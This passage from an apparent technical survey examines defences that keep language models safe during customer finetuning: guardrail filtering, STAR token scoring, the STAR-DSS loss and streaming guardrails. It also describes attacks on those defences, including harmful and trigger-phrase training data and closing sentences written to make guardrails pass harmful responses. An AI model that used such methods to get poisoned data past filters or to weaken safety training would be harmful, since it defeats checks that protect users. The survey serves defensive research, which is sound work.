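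Goel and colleagues tested the method on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range, across these models, of the share of HEx-PHI requests that got a harmful answer. Constrained finetuning is their name for the loss that Peng and colleagues call Deep Token.

| Finetuning data | Plain finetuning | Constrained finetuning | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful examples | 96.27–97.27% | 4.33–14.00% | 1.67–9.06% |
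| Alpaca with 1–9% harmful examples | 62.67–94.81% | 3.33–12.00% | 1.00–9.00% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 10.00–94.67% | 9.33–46.00% | 3.67–18.00% |
| 100 examples that teach total obedience | 4.33–22.83% | 1.00–20.17% | 0.83–16.00% |

The method protected the models well against openly harmful data but less well against the obedience examples, which contain no harmful request for a probe to detect. With those examples, two of the five models still gave harmful answers about 16% of the time.

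The constrained loss also did far better here than in Peng and colleagues' tests, where it gave almost no protection on the file with 5% harmful data. The two teams used different models and training settings, and the difference in their results is a reason not to rely on any single comparison between defences.

On the Alpaca mixtures, the risk-adjusted weight lowered the quality of ordinary answers in 21 of 25 cases, by at most six percentage points. The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because four of the five models got worse at maths by training on it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 79.38% of questions correctly before any finetuning, 73.62% after plain finetuning and 77.18% after risk-adjusted finetuning. In such a case, staying near the reference model would help even if it stopped the model from learning anything new.

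Some of the benefit also comes without estimating risk. When Goel and colleagues trained on the 300 harmful examples with the weight β fixed at 0.9, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 9.3% of requests and Llama-3.2-3B to 6.7%. With an adjustable weight, the rates were 9.06% and 6.67%. Similar results are expected when every example is harmful, because the right setting is then always the maximum. An adjustable weight is more useful on mixed files, where a fixed high weight would also hinder the model from learning the harmless examples.

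### Harmful examples that the filter misses

If the guardrail labels a harmful example safe, the example enters training with a weight of 1 on every token, as it would without a filter.

Peng and colleagues show how much the filter's accuracy matters by replacing Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, which misses 3% of PureBad, with Llama Guard-3-8B, which misses 18%. The finetuned model's score fell from 79.23 to 56.35 on AdvBench and from 56.36 to 40.61 on HEx-PHI. The worse filter was the larger model, so a provider can't choose a guardrail by size.

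The same miss rate is more dangerous in a larger file, because it lets through more harmful examples. In the previous section's example of 10,000 conversations, 50 of them harmful, a guardrail that misses 3% of the harmful ones would let through one or two, and one that misses 18% would let through nine. If the file had 100,000 conversations, 500 of them harmful, the same guardrails would let through 15 and 90.

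Weighting each response by the guardrail's probability that it is safe, rather than by a safe-or-unsafe label, would reduce the influence of borderline examples. It would not help when the guardrail assigns a high probability to the wrong label.

### Mixed responses

Guardrails make more mistakes when a response contains both harmful and reassuring text. Peng and colleagues wrote two short closing sentences, one to mislead Granite Guardian and one to mislead Llama Guard. They added each to every response in PureBad without changing the harmful text. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses that each guardrail labelled safe.

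| Guardrail | PureBad | With Granite Guardian sentence | With Llama Guard sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15 | 13 | 37 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18 | 19 | 22 |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3 | 34 | 16 |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3 | 22 | 13 |
| Granite Guardian-3.2-5B | 3 | 14 | 12 |

Altering the finetuning file with one sentence raised the best filter's miss rate from 3% to 34%. After finetuning on the examples that passed, Llama-3.2-1B had safety scores of 3.63 on HEx-PHI and 14.81 on AdvBench. Finetuning on the same altered file without a filter gave 3.63 and 1.35, so filtering had become almost useless.

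With Llama Guard-3-8B and the closing sentence written for it, the miss rate rose only from 18% to 22%, but the AdvBench score fell from 56.35 to 26.92. Four more harmful examples seem unlikely to explain such a large drop. The guardrail may have missed more damaging examples, or the closing sentence may have changed what the model learned from each example. Either way, a provider can't predict a finetuned model's safety from the guardrail's miss rate alone.

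The sentences mostly work within one family of guardrails, so a simple improvement would be to keep only the examples that both Llama Guard-3-1B and Granite Guardian-3.1-2B label safe. The first sentence would then get at most 13% of the harmful examples through, since Llama Guard-3-1B would catch the rest. But if an attacker submitted 100 harmful examples, 13 could still get through, which is more than it took to undo GPT-3.5's safety training. The stricter filter would probably also reject more harmless data.

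This evidence comes from a deliberate attack, so it is a weaker guide to how often a careless customer's file would fool a guardrail. Such customers don't write sentences to mislead a filter, but their logs could still contain milder versions of such sentences, because chat models often surround a risky answer with warnings and disclaimers.

The probe in *Learning to Stay Safe* avoids this attack because it reads only the prompt, so a closing sentence in the response can't affect it. For the same reason, it can't detect a harmful passage in the answer to an innocent question.

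### Useful text that the filter discards

If the guardrail does catch a mixed response, the customer loses the harmless part as well. How much this hurts the finetuned model depends on the file. When Shen and colleagues used SEAL to drop 10% of a harmless file with 49,900 examples, the finetuned model was about as good at the task as one trained on the whole file, with a win rate of 49.84%. A customer with a few hundred examples has less to spare, especially if the risky ones mostly come from one part of the task, such as a security company's answers about malware.

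Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence that it matters whether one filters tokens or whole responses. They scored every token in a finetuning dataset for risk and used the scores in two ways. They either removed the riskiest tokens, or averaged the scores over each response and removed the riskiest responses. Removing whole responses gave a substantially worse combination of safety and task quality.

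### Where finetuning moves a model towards harm

If whole responses are too coarse a unit, the provider needs to know which parts of a response do the damage. To find out, Li and colleagues compared three models: the original safety-trained model, the finetuned model, and a deliberately damaged model that they had trained on harmful data. At every token in the customer's responses, they computed a difference between two KL divergences:

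ΔKL = KL(finetuned model, original model) − KL(finetuned model, damaged model)

The value is high when the finetuned model's prediction is far from the original model's and close to the damaged model's.

In the three-word example from the first section, the original model gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.80 and "Sure" 0.10, and finetuning changed these to 0.30 and 0.60. The finetuned model's divergence from the original was about 0.78. Suppose the damaged model gives "Sorry" 0.10 and "Sure" 0.80. The finetuned model's divergence from the damaged model is then about 0.16, so ΔKL is 0.78 − 0.16 = 0.62. Before finetuning, ΔKL would have been −1.46, because the model's divergence was 0 from the original and about 1.46 from the damaged model.

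Comparing with both the original model and a model trained on harmful answers is more informative than measuring the distance from the original alone, because harmless training also changes a model's predictions. Learning a retailer's house style, for example, moves them away from the original's, but not particularly towards those of the model trained on harmful answers.

The largest shifts towards the damaged model were in the first few tokens, where openings that agree to a harmful request replaced refusals. This fits the account of shallow safety training in the previous section. But marked shifts also occurred further on, including at the seventh token and late in some responses. Some of these tokens named something harmful, such as "crime", while others looked innocuous.

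Since the first tokens stood out, Li and colleagues tried giving the first five tokens of every response a weight of zero. Compared with plain finetuning, this made the model safer on HEx-PHI but worse at the SlimOrca tasks. The opening of a harmless answer often sets its format and approach, which the model doesn't learn if it never trains on openings.

Masking also leaves those five positions unprotected. All positions share the same parameters, so training on the rest of the response can still change how the model begins its answers. Deep Token protects them, but it can reduce performance on the customer's task. In Peng and colleagues' test on the GSM8K file with 5% harmful data, the model trained with Deep Token answered 12.36% of maths questions correctly, compared with 32.98% after plain finetuning.

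### One response under five treatments

Suppose an IT company uploads a 100-token support answer about a locked account. Tokens 41 to 60 explain how to break into a colleague's account, and the other 80 are good advice. The table shows the total weight on imitating each part, where one token at full weight counts as 1.

| Treatment | Good advice | Harmful passage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the response | 80 | 20 |
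| Drop the response | 0 | 0 |
| Mask the first five tokens | 75 | 20 |
| One soft weight of 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct token weights | 80 | 0 |

Keeping the response teaches the model both the company's procedure and the break-in method. The harmful part may have more influence than its length suggests, because unlikely tokens produce stronger updates. If the model gives the 80 good tokens an average probability of 0.70 and the 20 harmful tokens an average of 0.05, the average push on a token's raw score is 0.30 for the good tokens and 0.95 for the harmful ones. The total push is 24 from the good advice and 19 from the harmful passage, so a fifth of the text supplies 44% of it.

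If a response contains good advice followed by a harmful passage, dropping the whole response keeps the model from learning either part. Masking the first five tokens removes some of the good advice and none of the harmful passage.

At a risk of 0.5, Goel and colleagues' formula gives a soft weight of 0.5, which halves the imitation of both parts and uses the other half of the weight to keep the model near the reference model. At a risk of 0.9, the imitation totals for the two parts would be 14.4 and 3.6. The ratio is four to one at every setting, so the provider can reduce how much the model learns from the response but can't change the mixture.

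Only token weights can change that ratio, and they depend on finding the right 20 tokens. Suppose the scoring misses 5 of them and wrongly flags 8 tokens of good advice. The model then learns to imitate 72 good tokens and 5 harmful ones, which keeps 90% of the useful signal and removes 75% of the harmful signal. The harmful passage also stays in the text, so the model learns from the last 40 tokens how to continue after giving break-in instructions.

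## Scoring a response part by part with a guardrail model

To weight the tokens in a mixed response, a provider must first find the harmful ones. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* does this with the same guardrail models that filter whole responses. Peng and colleagues run the guardrail on the opening of a response, then on slightly longer openings until it has covered the whole response. They call this series of safety estimates the STAR score, short for Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response.

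### Computing the score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the response after every M tokens. Each piece is a chunk, and the last one may be shorter.
2. For each chunk, give the guardrail the customer's prompt and the response from its first token to the end of that chunk.
3. Read the guardrail's raw scores (logits) for the words "safe" and "unsafe".
4. Convert the difference into a probability, and give that score to every token in the chunk.

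For chunk k, with raw scores s_k and u_k, the formula is the sigmoid function from the first section:

STAR_k = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_k − u_k))

Take the 100-token support answer from the previous section, in which tokens 41 to 60 explain how to break into a colleague's account. With M = 5 there are 20 chunks, so the guardrail runs 20 times, on the first 5 tokens, the first 10, and so on up to 100. Suppose the difference between the raw scores stays constant within each part of the answer:

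| Where the text so far ends | s − u | STAR score |
|---|---|---|
| In the good advice before the passage | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| In the break-in passage | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| In the good advice after the passage | 1.39 | 0.80 |

If the provider used these scores to weight how strongly the model learns to imitate each part, the good advice would have a total weight of 40 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.80 = 70, and the harmful passage would have 20 × 0.10 = 2. The ratio would be 35 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 if the whole response had a single weight.

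The scores depend on the guardrail and the customer's file but not on the model being trained, so the provider can compute them once and reuse them in every pass over the data. For very large files, Peng and colleagues suggest scoring one batch of examples while the model trains on the previous one.

### The comparison with a value function

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from its current position. In a board game, this could be the chance of winning from the current arrangement of pieces. Peng and colleagues describe the STAR score as a stand-in for a value function, and in their conference slides they explain it with the question "Given what I've seen so far, am I on a safe trajectory?" The position is the text so far, and the reward is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe.

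A guardrail's score is only loosely comparable to a value function, because a real value function would account for how the response might continue and how often those continuations would be harmful. The guardrail grades only the text it has, without sampling continuations. Models such as Llama Guard were also designed to classify complete responses.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) presents StreamGuard, a guardrail that comes closer to a real value function. To make its training data, four language models each write four continuations of an unfinished response. Another guardrail scores the 16 completed responses for harm, and the average is the target StreamGuard learns to predict. The paper gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but will probably lead to some. If 14 of the 16 completed responses scored 1 and the other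 two scored 0, the target would be 0.875.

Such a value depends on which model writes the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B to write them, the trained guardrail raised an alarm by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 93.8% of test responses, compared with 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5 7B. The STAR score doesn't use a model to write continuations, so it is not the value of any particular model's future behaviour.

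The difference matters for the opening of a response. "Sure, here is" contains nothing harmful, but learning to begin that way after a harmful request causes much of the damage in finetuning. A method that flagged only already harmful text would train the model on those words at full weight, whereas a value function would give them a low safety score because harmful text is likely to follow. The STAR score may have some of the same effect, since the guardrail also reads the prompt and can score a compliant opening lower when the request is for malware.

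### How the score changes over a response

Peng and colleagues used Granite Guardian-3.1-2B to plot the average STAR score from the beginning to the end of responses in several datasets.

| Responses | Average STAR score |
|---|---|
| PureBad (all harmful) | Near 0 throughout |
| GSM8K (all harmless) | Near 1 throughout |
| PureBad with a safe-sounding opening | High at first, then falling as the harmful text appears |
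| PureBad with a reassuring close | Low until a sharp rise near the end |

The low scores at the start of PureBad responses suggest that the guardrail often detects a bad answer before it reaches the instructions. The prompt alone can't explain these scores, because the same prompts get high scores when the response opens with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request".

The reassuring close is the text that misled Granite Guardian in the previous section. It says the response contains no harmful content and the reader should disregard what came before. A whole-response filter uses only the last point on the curve, where this text has its effect.

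The end of the response can't change the STAR scores of earlier chunks, because the guardrail scored those chunks before reading it. The harmful text keeps its low scores, and only the last few chunks get high ones. This is the main advantage of scoring a response in parts, and it doesn't require a better guardrail.

Peng and colleagues also wrote a response that refuses to provide a script for exploiting a database, then offers one for stealing from a bank, then refuses again. They scored it one word at a time with Llama Guard-3-8B. The score rose during the first refusal, dropped sharply at the offer and rose again at the end. They found similar patterns with other guardrails, including Granite Guardian-3.1-8B.

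These tests use averages and artificial examples with obvious changes of tone. They show that the score moves in the right direction, but not how often it drops at the right word. Measuring that would require responses where people had marked the start of the harm, and Peng and colleagues report no such test.

### Errors from scoring everything so far

A STAR score describes the whole response up to a given point, but the provider uses it to weight only the newest chunk. This can cause errors before, during and after a harmful passage.

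The beginning of a harmful passage may look harmless. Suppose the break-in instructions in the support answer start with "Open the admin console and", and this five-token chunk gets a score of 0.95. The passage's total weight is then 5 × 0.95 + 15 × 0.10 = 6.25, about three times what it was before. The five missed tokens may also be especially damaging, because the answer switches from good advice to harmful instructions there.

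A provider has the complete response before training starts, so it could reduce this error by lowering the score of any chunk that comes just before a sharp fall in scores. STAR uses later text only within a chunk, where the guardrail computes the first token's score after reading the last token.

The score may stay low after the harmful passage, even though the text is harmless again. If the last 40 tokens of the support answer scored 0.10 instead of 0.80, the total weight on good advice would fall from 70 to 42. The customer would lose 40% of the useful signal with no gain in safety.

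The score may also recover too easily. In the response about the database, the final refusal raised the score even though the offer of a bank-robbing script was still in the text, so the model would learn to refuse after complying. More seriously, a reassuring sentence in the middle of a response might raise the scores of harmful text that comes after it. Peng and colleagues tested misleading text at the beginning and end of responses, but an attacker could put some in every paragraph.

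### Choosing the chunk size

Scoring smaller chunks tracks changes within a response more closely but requires more runs of the guardrail. If the guardrail rereads the response from the beginning each time, it reads 5 + 10 + … + 100 = 1,050 tokens to score a 100-token response with M = 5, not counting the prompt. With M = 1, it reads 5,050.

Peng and colleagues measured how many minutes the two- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Granite Guardian-3.1 (2B and 8B) took to score 100 examples on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

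| Tokens per chunk | PureBad, 2B | PureBad, 8B | GSM8K, 2B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 4.61 | 1.20 | 3.35 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

At these rates, scoring 10,000 examples like those in GSM8K with the smaller guardrail would take 25 minutes at M = 5 and two hours at M = 1. With the larger guardrail, it would take a little over an hour at M = 5 and about five and a half hours at M = 1. A provider would have to repeat this scoring for every new file.

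To measure the effect on safety, Peng and colleagues finetuned models on harmful responses with a misleading close, changing only the chunk size.

| Chunk size | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 73.64 | 86.92 |
| M = 5 | 70.60 | 82.88 |
| M = 10 | 68.48 | 84.23 |
| M = 15 | 65.15 | 81.54 |

On HEx-PHI, safety declines steadily as the chunks get larger, by a total of 8.49 points, or 28 of the 330 answers. On AdvBench, M = 10 did better than M = 5 by about seven answers out of 520. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the paper gives only one result for each setting.

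Peng and colleagues use M = 5 in their main experiments. Increasing M from 1 to 5 cuts scoring time by about 70 to 80% and lowers safety by three or four points. On PureBad, using even larger chunks saves little additional time. But even with M = 15, the finetuned model was far safer than when whole responses were filtered from PureBad with a misleading close added, which left safety scores of 3.63 and 14.81. Some of that gap comes from the training method rather than the guardrail model's scores, but a provider with little computing power could apparently use large chunks and keep most of the benefit.

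Fixed-length chunks often end mid-sentence, where their meaning may be unclear. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks a response at the end of each sentence, and it was trained on responses cut off at those points. A provider could compute STAR scores this way, but Peng and colleagues tested only fixed lengths. Sentence-length chunks would probably give more reliable scores, but a long sentence that starts safe and becomes harmful would get a single score.

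### Guardrails made for unfinished text

Since 2025, several research teams have built streaming guardrails, which check a response while a model is still writing it so that the system can stop a harmful answer before the user has read all of it. In the basic design described in *FreoStream* (2026), the guardrail labels each new token safe or unsafe, and the system either continues or blocks the rest of the response.

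Guardrails trained to judge complete responses can do badly when they score a response part by part. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B to label complete responses, then tested it on the same kind of response one token at a time. The classifier correctly passed 93.29% of harmless responses when it checked only the complete text, but 63.18% when it checked after every token, because each check was another chance for a false alarm. Its detection of harmful responses rose from 92.28% to 98.44%.

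This may also be a problem for STAR, which applies ordinary guardrails to unfinished text too. But a false alarm does less harm in finetuning, where it lowers the weight of one chunk, than in a chatbot, where it can end a conversation. The average score near 1 on GSM8K suggests that false alarms are rare on maths problems, although they may be more common in harmless text about medicine or computer security.

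The main difficulty in training a streaming guardrail is getting labels for individual tokens. Li, Sheng and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. Within harmful sentences, the researchers then labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and words such as prepositions as harmless. They admit that this rule can't capture every nuance.

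In FineHarm, only 46.0% of the sentences in harmful responses to harmful prompts were labeled harmful. One of the paper's examples begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a guide for people who want to do it anyway.

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a more elaborate way to label tokens. Several language models continue an unsafe response from each position in it. If at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial, that position is a candidate for the start of the harm. A large language model then checks whether the text up to that point is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next. This check is necessary because some models continue harmfully whatever the last token was. The first position to pass both tests marks the start of the harm, and every token from there on is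 labeled unsafe.

These labelling rules would produce different weights in finetuning. On the 100-token support answer, weights that exactly matched Qwen3Guard's labels would keep the first 40 tokens and discard the rest, including 40 tokens of good advice. Weights that exactly matched FineHarm's labels would keep all 80 good tokens and a few small words from the harmful passage. Qwen3Guard's rule makes sense for a chatbot, which stops at the first unsafe token anyway, but in training it wastes the good tokens that come later.

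Streaming guardrails could also make scoring faster. Qwen3Guard's streaming version does not reprocess earlier tokens, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the response. A provider could use it to score every token of a finished response in one pass, and wouldn't need large chunks to save time. *PGuard* (2026) takes its risk scores from the internal state of the model that writes the response, and can send only the flagged content to a slower, more thorough guardrail. For finetuning, a provider could run the customer's responses through the frozen reference model, which it already has, and take the scores from that model's internal state.

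### How accurately they find the first unsafe token

Alibaba's team tested Qwen3Guard on 813 unsafe responses. Annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence in each, because they seldom agree on the exact token where unsafe content begins. In almost 86% of the responses, the first token that the guardrail flagged was in the marked sentence. The team also tested it on 569 responses that included a model's reasoning before its answer, which tends to be long and informal. The guardrail detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of these.

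Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked sentence is the first sentence in 91% of the 813 responses. A guardrail that raised an alarm at the start of every response would therefore have scored about 91%, which is higher than the 86% reported. The harm begins later in only about 73 responses, and only these resemble the mixed responses that token-level weighting is meant for.

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard on the same 813 responses. They count an alarm as on time if it comes before the end of the marked sentence. The last column is the share of harmless responses flagged in a separate test that uses harmless text resembling harmful text.

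| Guardrail (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful responses without raising more false alarms. But an alarm that comes several sentences early still counts as on time, so the comparison can't show which guardrail finds the start of the harm more precisely.

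Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, provide better evidence on where in a response guardrails raise the alarm. People marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses whose unsafe parts were easy to locate. Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the guardrail trained on FineHarm both tended to raise the alarm before the first marked token. Fang and colleagues suggest that these guardrails react to single suspicious words instead of the meaning of the text. In finetuning, early alarms would mostly make the customer lose some harmless text, whereas late ones would let the model learn harmful text.

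Their own method uses no token labels. They take an ordinary guardrail, the whole-response version of Qwen3Guard, and find features (patterns of internal activity) that are much stronger in unsafe examples than in safe ones. They typically keep the 32 most informative features and score each token's risk as a weighted sum of those features' strengths. On the 300 responses, this method's alarms followed the distribution of the marked tokens much more closely than the other two guardrails' alarms did. This supports STAR's assumption that a guardrail trained on whole responses already contains useful information about their parts. It also suggests that the final "safe" and "unsafe" scores may not be the best way to extract that information.

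### Use in training

Streaming guardrails have rarely been used to set training weights. In a small experiment, Li, Sheng and colleagues used theirs to weight tokens in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the rejected answers, tokens with higher harm scores received more weight, so training pushed the model away from them more strongly. GPT-4.1 rated the resulting model less harmful than one trained without the weights, but its average helpfulness rating fell slightly, from 5.61 to 5.42 out of 10. Li, Sheng and colleagues call this work preliminary, and they were trying to make an uncensored model safer rather than protect a safe model during user finetuning.

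Alibaba's team also used the whole-response version of Qwen3Guard as a reward in reinforcement learning, but that version did not score individual tokens. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of using a streaming guardrail to set token weights for user finetuning. The STAR experiments all use ordinary guardrails, so it is unclear how much a specialised one would improve the results.

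## Training on the scores: the weighted loss

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* gives every token two penalties, the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence from the reference model. The STAR score of the token's chunk sets the balance between them.

### The loss, term by term

For one response, the STAR-DSS loss is a sum over its tokens:

L = Σ_t [ V_t × ℓ_t + (1 − V_t) × λ × KL_t ]

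Here V_t is the STAR score of the chunk that contains token t, and ℓ_t is the cross-entropy loss on that token. KL_t is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at that position, with the finetuned model first. The constant λ (lambda) sets the overall strength of the KL penalty. The provider chooses it once for the whole job, and Peng and colleagues use 0.5.

The loss is the same as in plain finetuning if every chunk scores 1, and only the KL penalty remains if every chunk scores 0. With λ = 0.5, the weights on imitation and on the KL penalty are equal at a score of one third. A chunk that scores 0.40 therefore still has more weight on imitation (0.40) than on staying near the reference model (0.30), even though the guardrail rates it as more likely to be unsafe than safe.

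As an example, take one five-token chunk from each part of the support answer about the locked account: the good advice, the break-in passage and the good advice after it. Suppose every token has a cross-entropy loss of 2.0 and a KL divergence of 0.3.

| Chunk | Score | Imitation: 5 × V × 2.0 | KL penalty: 5 × (1 − V) × 0.5 × 0.3 | Total | Plain finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice before | 0.95 | 9.50 | 0.04 | 9.54 | 10 |
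| Break-in passage | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.68 | 10 |
| Good advice after | 0.80 | 8.00 | 0.15 | 8.15 | 10 |

Weighting by the scores reduces the break-in passage's share of the imitation loss from a third in plain finetuning to about 5% (1.00 out of 18.50).

Putting the finetuned model first makes the KL penalty more sensitive to words that the reference model avoids. If finetuning raises such a word's probability from 0.01% to 5%, the penalty is about 0.26, compared with about 0.05 if the reference model comes first. Putting the finetuned model first is better for safety because the main danger is that the model starts writing things it used to avoid.

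Goel and colleagues keep some pull towards the reference model even on harmless data, whereas in STAR-DSS that pull fades as the score approaches 1. They also warn that training can become unstable if the weights change abruptly. STAR-DSS weights can jump from 0.95 to 0.10 between neighbouring chunks, but each token keeps the same weights throughout training, which probably reduces this risk.

### What it means to suppress unsafe text

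No part of the dynamic safety shaping loss makes unsafe text less likely than it was before training, though the phrase "suppressing unsafe content" in Peng and colleagues' abstract could suggest otherwise. Their conference slides use the more accurate phrase "selective gradient updates".

Training starts from the reference model, where the KL penalty is zero, so the penalty has no effect on the first update. In that update, a token with a score of 0.10 gets a tenth of its usual push towards the customer's data. The penalty counteracts this push only once the model has moved away from the reference.

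The three-word example from the first section shows how far an unsafe token can move. The reference model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.80 and "Sure" 0.10, and the customer's data has "Sure". That token has a score of 0.10, so imitation first pushes the raw score for "Sure" up with a strength of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. As "Sure" becomes more likely, this push weakens and the KL penalty pushes back harder. The two balance when "Sure" reaches a probability of about 0.23, whereas plain finetuning would keep pushing it towards 1.

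So a score of 0.10 still allows some imitation, and the effect can be larger for a model that starts out safer. If the reference model gave "Sure" a probability of only 0.1%, the balance point would be about 5.5%, a 55-fold increase. With a score of 0.01, it would be about 0.9%. Training would approach these points if it continued long enough and every example had "Sure" at this position, so a real job might stop well short of them. Even so, the guardrail needs to give harmful text a score very close to 0, not just below 0.5. On PureBad, the average score was near 0 throughout.

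Peng and colleagues compare their loss loosely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. The larger the advantage, the more strongly the model learns to repeat the action. In common versions of this training, an advantage can also be negative, which makes the model less likely to repeat a bad action. A STAR score can't fall below 0, so the worst score only stops the model from learning to imitate that part of the response.

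The method therefore preserves the reference model's existing faults in unsafe contexts. When Peng and colleagues started Llama-3.2-1B's answers to AdvBench requests with phrases such as "Sure, here is", the original model gave a safe answer only 13.27% of the time. On the later tokens of a harmful training response, the KL penalty keeps the finetuned model's predictions close to the original model's. The penalty would also slightly counteract any other training data that taught the model to stop and refuse partway through a harmful answer.

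A STAR-DSS model did better on this test, with a safety score of 44.42. But its training data included safe answers to harmful requests. A guardrail should score these answers near 1, so the model would imitate them at almost full strength. The KL penalty alone can't have produced an improvement over the reference model.

### Masking and lowering the probability

A provider that has found the unsafe tokens could also give them a weight of zero, or train the model to avoid them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, compare the first approach, masking, with unlikelihood training, in which a risky token with probability p has this penalty:

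ℓ_t = −log(1 − p)

The penalty pushes the token's raw score down with a strength equal to p, so it acts more strongly on tokens the model is more likely to write. The next table applies each treatment to "Sure" in the three-word example, assuming the other two words keep their original ratio.

| Treatment | Push when "Sure" is at 0.10 | Push when "Sure" is at 0.60 | Where "Sure" ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
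| Plain finetuning | Up 0.90 | Up 0.40 | Near 1 |
| Masking | None | None | Depends on the other tokens |
| STAR-DSS, score 0.10 | Up 0.09 | Down 0.24 | About 0.23 |
| Unlikelihood | Down 0.10 | Down 0.60 | Near 0 |

Unlikelihood training is the only one of these methods that pushes an unsafe token's probability below its original value, so it can correct a fault in the reference model. However, it does more damage when the scoring is wrong. If a guardrail wrongly flags a sentence of good advice, STAR-DSS leaves the model mostly unchanged on that sentence, while unlikelihood training teaches the model not to write it. Unlikelihood training also doesn't specify what should replace the token it makes less likely, whereas the KL penalty pulls the model toward the reference model's whole prediction.

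Wang and colleagues encountered this weakness when they continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier sorted the Reddit sentences into not toxic, possibly toxic and definitely toxic. They could mask both the possibly and definitely toxic sentences, but unlikelihood training on the possibly toxic ones slightly degraded the model, so they used it only on the definitely toxic ones.

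Even so, the unlikelihood model was worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for masking and 17.41 for ordinary training on everything. This is probably because the model had learned to avoid Reddit's style along with the toxic content. A security company that finetunes a model on discussions of malware could have the same problem, because its harmless text resembles its harmful text.

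Both methods produced much less toxic text than ordinary training, and the models' internal states separated toxic from harmless comments better.

A second experiment was closer to user finetuning. Wang and colleagues finetuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the risky tokens. They then asked the model about the authors and measured how often it wrote a name.

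| Training | Answers with a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Plain finetuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masking | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The original model often copied the name from the question. After training with masking, the model used "he" or "she" instead, although nothing in the loss discouraged names. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write certain tokens is enough to discourage them. But removing an incentive can't explain why the rate of copying names fell so far below the original model's 57.5%. Training on the other tokens must have changed what the model predicted in place of the names.

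In this case the change was welcome, but in user finetuning a similar change could be unwelcome. If a customer's file contains thousands of answers that begin by doing what the user asked, masking the few harmful answers would not stop the model from becoming more compliant. The KL penalty in STAR-DSS resists such changes at every token with a low score, which is its main advantage over masking.

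The size of this advantage is hard to judge. Setting λ to 0 would turn STAR-DSS into a soft version of masking, but the lowest value Peng and colleagues report is 0.25.

### Running the training job

A STAR-DSS job has four steps:

1. Run the guardrail over every response in the customer's file, once per chunk.
2. Store each score together with its token position.
3. Turn the stored scores into two weights for every token, V for imitation and (1 − V) × λ for the KL penalty.
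4. Train. For each batch, compute both penalties at every token, multiply them by their weights, add them up and update the model.

According to Peng and colleagues, the stored weights add little overhead during training. The KL penalty adds its own overhead because it requires the reference model's predictions for the same text. The provider must either keep the reference model in memory during training or compute and store its predictions in advance.

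Peng and colleagues use these settings in all their finetuning experiments unless they specify otherwise:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Tokens per chunk (M) | 5 |
| KL constant (λ) | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Schedule | 3% warm-up, then cosine decay |
| Passes over the data | 10 |
| Batch size | 4 per device |
| Maximum length | 2,048 tokens |
| Optimiser | AdamW, no weight decay |

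On a single device, a batch size of 4 would mean 25 updates per pass over PureBad's 100 examples and 250 updates in total. The size of the early updates matters because the KL penalty has little effect until finetuning has changed the model. Warm-up keeps these updates small by raising the learning rate gradually from a very low value.

The choice of optimiser also affects what a low score does. AdamW scales its updates up when recent gradients (the raw adjustments computed from the loss) have been small. If every chunk in a file had a score of 0.10, the gradients from imitation would all be a tenth as large, but AdamW would largely cancel that reduction. Low weights alone would then do little to protect the model. They work better in a mixed file, where they reduce the influence of harmful tokens relative to harmless ones. On a file that is harmful throughout, most of the protection probably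 comes from the KL penalty.

### Choosing λ

Peng and colleagues tested four values of λ on the GSM8K file with 5% harmful examples, using Llama-3.2-1B and no additional safety data.

| λ | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35.56 | 46.50 | 58.11 | 82.12 | 94.04 |
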